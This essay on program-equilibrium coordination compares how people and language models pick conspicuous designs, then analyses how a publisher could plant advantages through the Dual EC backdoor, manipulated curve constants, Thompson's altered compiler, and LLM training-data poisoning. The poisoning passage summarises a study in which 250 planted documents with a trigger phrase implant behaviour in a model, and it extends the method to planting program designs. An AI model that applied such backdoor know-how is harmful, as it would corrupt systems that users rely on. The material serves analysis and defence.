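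Better instructions helped the models with some questions. When asked to choose a time of the week, a large majority of people trying to match chose Saturday night, while the models were divided between two answers. When the researchers told the models to choose as someone from Nottingham would, they chose Saturday night almost every time and agreed about 95 per cent of the time.

On another list, of four American states and Ontario, people chose Florida by a large margin. The same cultural instruction did not help the models, but when they were told to choose the option most unlike the others, they almost always chose Ontario. They then matched one another about as often as people did, but would usually have failed to match a person.

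Mixing people and models reduced coordination. When the researchers combined human answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, the Nottingham score for trying to match fell by 0.87, most of the margin by which people had beaten random choice. The cultural instruction reduced the loss to 0.49. In Amsterdam the loss was 0.54 without the instruction and 0.09 with it. A designer who writes her own code may thus find it harder to match a designer who relies on a model than one who does not, unless the model has good instructions about whom to match.

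### From one-word answers to programs

These experiments probably overstate how often designers would write identical programs, because programs are much longer than a city's name. Ballestero and colleagues also corrected spelling mistakes, ignored capital letters and merged singular and plural forms before counting matches, whereas CliqueBot requires an exact match. If two designers both choose the same kind of CliqueBot 72 per cent of the time but write exactly the same text in only a tenth of those cases, their programs match 7.2 per cent of the time and each designer can expect 1.14 points.

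The same experiments may understate how often designers would cooperate, because FairBots and Grounded FairBots can cooperate even if their designers find only similar ideas conspicuous.

The evidence closest to program design comes from Critch's informal polls, in which about 95 per cent of respondents wrongly predicted that two FairBots would defect. If the predictions were independent, two respondents would agree about 90 per cent of the time, far more often than people agreed on cities or colours. Critch and colleagues report that the most common reason for the wrong prediction was a mistaken belief in an endless regress.

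The polls asked people to predict an outcome, not to design a program. But a designer who makes this mistake has no reason to submit FairBot in the hope of meeting another. She might prefer CliqueBot, which obviously cooperates with its own copy, but she would then need to match the other designer's text exactly. Shared intuitions could therefore lead designers to choose the same approach, even though it makes cooperation harder.

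CupodBot creates a similar risk, since Critch and colleagues report that many readers expect it to achieve mutual cooperation more easily than FairBot does. If two designers both trusted that intuition and set high limits on proof length, they would both choose CupodBot, and their programs would still fail to cooperate.

Learning the theorem changes what a designer should submit, so whether designers find the same program conspicuous may depend on what they have read. Suppose that 5 per cent of designers know that FairBots cooperate with each other and submit FairBot, while the rest submit incompatible CliqueBots. FairBot's designers earn 1.1 points on average and the others earn about 1. If half of all designers know the theorem, FairBot's designers earn an average of 2. Teaching designers this surprising result could help them more than agreeing on which CliqueBot is the most famous.

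None of these experiments had people or models write programs for each other to read. Tournaments between such programs come closer, but an entrant who wants the highest total score has a reason to exploit weak entries as well as to cooperate with strong ones. In a direct test, separate teams or models would each submit one program without contacting each other. The organisers would tell them the payoffs and the rules for running the code without mentioning any existing design, and would pay each team only for its own points.

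A second group would write programs for the same game but expect to play against a fixed set of opponents chosen by the organisers. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the similarity between programs comes from shared habits and how much comes from trying to cooperate, as the picking and matching conditions did for one-word answers. The organisers could also compare pairs that used the same model, pairs that used different models, and pairs in which one program came from a person.

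Researchers would need to run every program against every other and count how often both programs cooperated and how often their texts matched. Suppose eight of twenty teams submit FairBots with different texts that all cooperate with one another, while the other twelve submit incompatible CliqueBots. No two texts match, but 28 of the 190 pairs cooperate.

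## Whether a conspicuous design can be planted

Someone has to write and publicise a program, and that person may later play against the people who adopt it. By contrast, nobody had made a city or a flower famous in order to win the focal-point experiments.

A publisher can make a plain CliqueBot file famous without any bad motive, because doing so helps her and everyone else who uses it. But once the file is famous, a designer who submits something else loses cooperation, so the publisher can take something extra for herself and the others will still use the file.

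### Three kinds of planted advantage

A publisher could openly write a file that favors her. Suppose the famous file is a CliqueBot with roles, like Tennenholtz's. Two ordinary users cooperate with each other, but a user who meets the publisher gets the lopsided split described earlier, 1.5 points to the publisher's 3.5. Anyone can see this in the code, but ordinary users would gain from switching to a fair file only if they switched together.

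A publisher could instead hide an exception for certain counterparts. The file might work like FairBot but also cooperate unconditionally with one particular program. (CupodTrollBot, which makes an exception of CupodBot, is a harmless example because the exception is easy to see in its short code.) The publisher then submits the favoured program, which defects, so the publisher gets 4 and the user gets 0. If 1 per cent of a user's opponents are the favoured program, the user's average falls only from 3 to 2.97, so the user may never notice. An exception could also make the file defect against a rival's program.

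The publisher could also include a weakness that only she can use, even after everyone has read the code. The program R described earlier cooperates with a DefectBot that carries a long enough comment, if a certain computation stops. If only R's author knows that the computation stops, and after how many steps, only she knows how to exploit R. Other designers can see the clause but can't tell whether it is dangerous.

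Cryptography offers the best-documented precedents, because its users also rely on published designs that few of them examine.

### A random-number standard with a secret key

Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is an algorithm that stretches a small amount of true randomness into a long series of random-looking numbers, which software uses to make secret keys. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the design, and the US standards institute, NIST, adopted it in June 2006 (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, *Dual EC*, 2015).

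The algorithm uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a whole number s is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from the result. Dual EC keeps a secret number s. If x(·) stands for a point's first coordinate, each step produces

output = x(sQ) and next secret number = x(sP).

An outsider who sees the output can't work out s. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. She can recover the point sQ from the output and multiply it by d:

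d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

The first coordinate of sP is the next secret number, so she can predict every later output. (The algorithm drops 16 bits from each output, but she can try all 65,536 possibilities.) The standard included P, Q and the whole algorithm, but reading them doesn't reveal d.

In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He wrote that Q could also have come from an open procedure, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

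Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reportedly told a standards committee about the possible back door in 2005. NIST then added instructions for generating new points but advised against using them, and products that used other points could not get government certification. When Ferguson and Dan Shumow announced the problem publicly in 2007, NIST replied that it had no evidence anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm.

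Dual EC was thousands of times slower than its alternatives, and its output was measurably biased. Yet in 2013 dozens of commercial software libraries still offered it, and it was the default in RSA Security's BSAFE library. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. A publisher who can influence standards, certification and defaults may therefore be able to make even a poor design widespread.

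Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA holds d. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the algorithm for its own use and was happy for others to choose different points. His account doesn't explain why the agency stopped Johnson from discussing an open way to generate Q. Newspapers reported in 2013 that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness.

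A later revision made the back door easier to use. The 2006 version let software mix in additional input, which often stopped the attack. In 2007 NIST added a step that made the attack work again. The step's official purpose was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the secret number. The publisher of a famous program would have a similar opportunity with every new version.

### A natural explanation for almost any choice

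The obvious remedy is to demand a public explanation for every constant. Cryptographers often use familiar numbers such as π, which they call "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers". In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) examined how much protection this gives. They imagined an official who knows a secret weakness in a small fraction of elliptic curves and wants to make one of those curves a standard. In place of a real weakness, they looked for curves with a coefficient that contains the string BADA55 when written in base 16.

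Several standards compute a curve's coefficients by hashing a published seed. SafeCurves quotes one of them as claiming that the parameters "cannot be predetermined". But an official who picks the seed can try many seeds and publish only the one he likes. Using 41 graphics processors, researchers took less than seven hours to find a suitable curve with a coefficient that starts with BADA55EC, which happens by chance about once in four billion tries.

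The researchers then replaced the arbitrary seed with natural constants. They allowed 17 constants and most of their reciprocals, ten hash functions, twelve input formats, nine ways to add a counter, eight ways to derive the two coefficients and about three ways to extract digits. Each choice sounds reasonable, and together they give roughly a million procedures. BADA55 should appear in a given coefficient about once in 136,000 procedures, so they could expect about eight successes. They published one that starts from the cosine of 1, with a plausible reason for every step.

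Perrin (2014), in *BADA55 elliptic curves*, pointed out that this example demonstrates a one-in-136,000 property, not the one-in-a-million property the researchers claimed they could target. Both figures are consistent with a million procedures. If a fraction ε of curves is weak and the official has N independent options, *Failures in NISTs ECC standards* (2016) gives 1 − (1 − ε)^N as his chance of finding at least one weak curve. For a one-in-a-million weakness and a million options, the chance is about 63 per cent.

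A stricter approach uses no seed and takes the smallest coefficient that gives a secure curve, but it still leaves the designer many choices. Bernstein and colleagues count four defensible security levels, eight sizes and eight shapes for the underlying prime number, 24 combinations of curve type and related requirements, and several smaller choices, such as whether to choose the prime or the coefficient first. Multiplied together, these give 294,912 options.

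| What the public demands | Defensible options | Chance of finding a one-in-100,000 weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural constants** | About a million | Over 99.9% |
| **The smallest coefficient** | 294,912 | 95% |
| **The fastest curve** | Fewer than 960 | Under 1% |

The last column applies the formula to the researchers' counts. These are estimates, because the researchers judged which explanations the public would accept. Bernstein also designed Curve25519, the paper's main example of a very fast curve, so he had an interest in showing that speed is a good criterion. Still, anyone can check a claim about speed by running the code.

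The result for the smallest coefficient bears on claims that a program is "the simplest". The one-bit language construction can make any program the shortest, but a language built for that purpose would look suspicious. Bernstein and colleagues show that a publisher may be able to combine several ordinary choices instead. If she can defend five languages, three ways to count length, four lists of permitted libraries and four tests of eligibility, she has 240 rules to choose from. Many would select the same file, but she can work out the results in private and publish the rule that suits her.

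Anyone can measure a program's length, just as they can measure speed. Users of cryptography want speed for its own sake, which limits what an official can propose. But designers in the program game want a short program mainly because the other designer may choose it too, so they have less reason to insist on one measure of length.

### Clean source code and an altered compiler

Even a short program with no unexplained constants depends on the system that runs it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can add a weakness that the source code doesn't contain.

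A compiler can carry information that is missing from its own source. In Thompson's harmless example, a programmer wants the C compiler to recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab character, whose code is 11. She writes the number 11 in the compiler's source and compiles it once. After that, she can replace the number in the source with the symbol, because the newly compiled compiler already translates the symbol to 11.

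Thompson used this for an attack. He changed the C compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. This second change used the self-copying trick that lets Howard's CliqueBot check its own text. Thompson could then delete both changes from the source, and the altered compiler would still insert them into every compiler it built from the clean source.

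According to thaliaarchi's *Trusting Trust*, Thompson later confirmed that he had carried out the attack inside his organisation. Someone discovered it because a bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself.

In the program game, an altered compiler could make a program defect even if its source code exactly matches the other program's. Thompson recalls that he and his collaborator Dennis Ritchie once accidentally wrote the same 20-line program, character for character. Suppose two designers independently wrote identical CliqueBots, but one used a compiler that made hers defect. The other program would detect the match and cooperate, so its designer would get 0 and the one with the altered compiler would get 4. FairBot has the same problem if it proves things about source code that isn't what runs. If the organisers compile both programs, the designers have to trust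 the organisers' compiler.

### Planting a design in training data

A publisher might also make her design conspicuous to language models by putting documents about it online. The closest evidence comes from research on "poisoning" (adding text to a model's training data to change its behaviour). *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a large study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

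They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked for every size of model, even though the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

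Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their percentage of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when they planted examples during fine-tuning to make a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

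Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching behaviour. The study did not test whether behaviour planted in the early training data survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. It also says an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, and it considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because defenders can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to her documents.

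The study did not test cooperation designs. The gibberish followed a special phrase, whereas a planted program would have to appear in answer to ordinary requests, despite all the other training data about CliqueBot and FairBot. To help CliqueBot's designers, the model would also have to reproduce an entire file exactly. But few people write about program games, so 250 documents could be a large part of a model's training data on the subject. They could also be ordinary tutorials with working code, which are harder to filter out than gibberish.

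Planting a program could work even if models return it only some of the time. If 60 per cent of designers ask a model for a program and it returns the planted file half the time, 30 per cent of all programs will be that file. Another designer who submits the file then expects 1.6 points, compared with 1 for a private version of CliqueBot, so she has a reason to adopt it even if she never uses a language model.

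### What each defence would catch

The table shows which planted advantages four defences would catch, with a separate column for an altered compiler.

| Defence | Open advantage | Hidden exception | Weakness only its author can use | Altered compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Derivation fixed in advance** | If the rule excludes it | If the rule determines the whole file | If it depends on a chosen constant | No |
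| **Independent implementations** | No | If it is in one version's code and not in the specification | If it is in one version's code and not in the specification | If the compilers are independent too |
| **Machine-checked proof** | If it violates the proved property | If it violates the proved property | If it violates the proved property | If the proof covers the compiled program |
| **Short code read whole** | Yes | Yes | Not reliably | No |

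Fixing a derivation in advance works only if the publisher can't calculate the results before she proposes the rule. Rivals could choose the rule together, or it could use a number that nobody can predict, such as a future lottery draw. Someone must also check the result. The Brainpool consortium's 2005 standard promised curves whose derivation anyone could verify. Bernstein and colleagues found that none of its curves below 512 bits came from the published procedure, and found no public discussion of the failure. (A procedure that does produce the curves appeared a few years later, so this may have been a simple mistake.)

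A rule that selects the shortest eligible program also excludes needless exceptions, because an extra clause makes a program longer. A publisher could avoid this only by building the exception into the language or a permitted library.

Independent implementations can't correct a flaw in the specification they share. RSA, Microsoft and the OpenSSL project each had their own code for Dual EC, but all used the same P and Q. To test the back door, researchers replaced these points with new ones for which they knew d, and fixed a bug that stopped OpenSSL's version from working. They could then break encrypted connections made with any of the libraries. The attack took less than three seconds on a small cluster for one library, and between one and three hours for most of the others.

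This defence suits FairBot and Grounded FairBot, since versions with different code can cooperate. CliqueBot's users all need the same file, but they can still compare compilers. A designer who suspects her compiler can compile its source code with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If neither compiler has been tampered with and compiling the same source always gives the same output, the final file should be identical to the one her original compiler produces from that source, so a difference would be a warning sign.

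A machine-checked proof could offer more protection in the program game than in cryptography. Nobody can prove that an elliptic curve has no undiscovered weakness, but a proof that a program never cooperates with a program that defects would cover every possible opponent, including one whose author knows a secret. It would rule out all three kinds of advantage when they work by making users cooperate with a defector. A designer who insisted on such a proof would reject R if it were exploitable, even if she couldn't find the comment that exploits it.

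The proof must cover the right property, though. Dual EC's supporters advertised "increased assurance" because the algorithm relied on a hard mathematical problem, but that didn't protect against someone who already knew d. Proving that a program can't be exploited doesn't show that it will cooperate with a rival's program, and proofs about a mathematical description of a program, like those of Duclaux and colleagues, don't cover the compiler.

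CliqueBot is the easiest program to check by reading, because if it is only a few lines long, a reader will see any exception in it. FairBot is harder to read in full because it includes a proof checker. Even code as short as Dual EC's two formulas can contain a weakness that only its author can use.

Users who find a planted exception may still have reason to keep it. A FairBot user can delete the clause and still cooperate with other users. But if the famous file is a CliqueBot, deleting the clause changes its text, so every other copy will defect against it. When the publisher's favoured program makes up 1 per cent of opponents and everyone else uses the famous file, a user who keeps the exception averages 2.97 points, while a user who is the only one to remove it gets 1.
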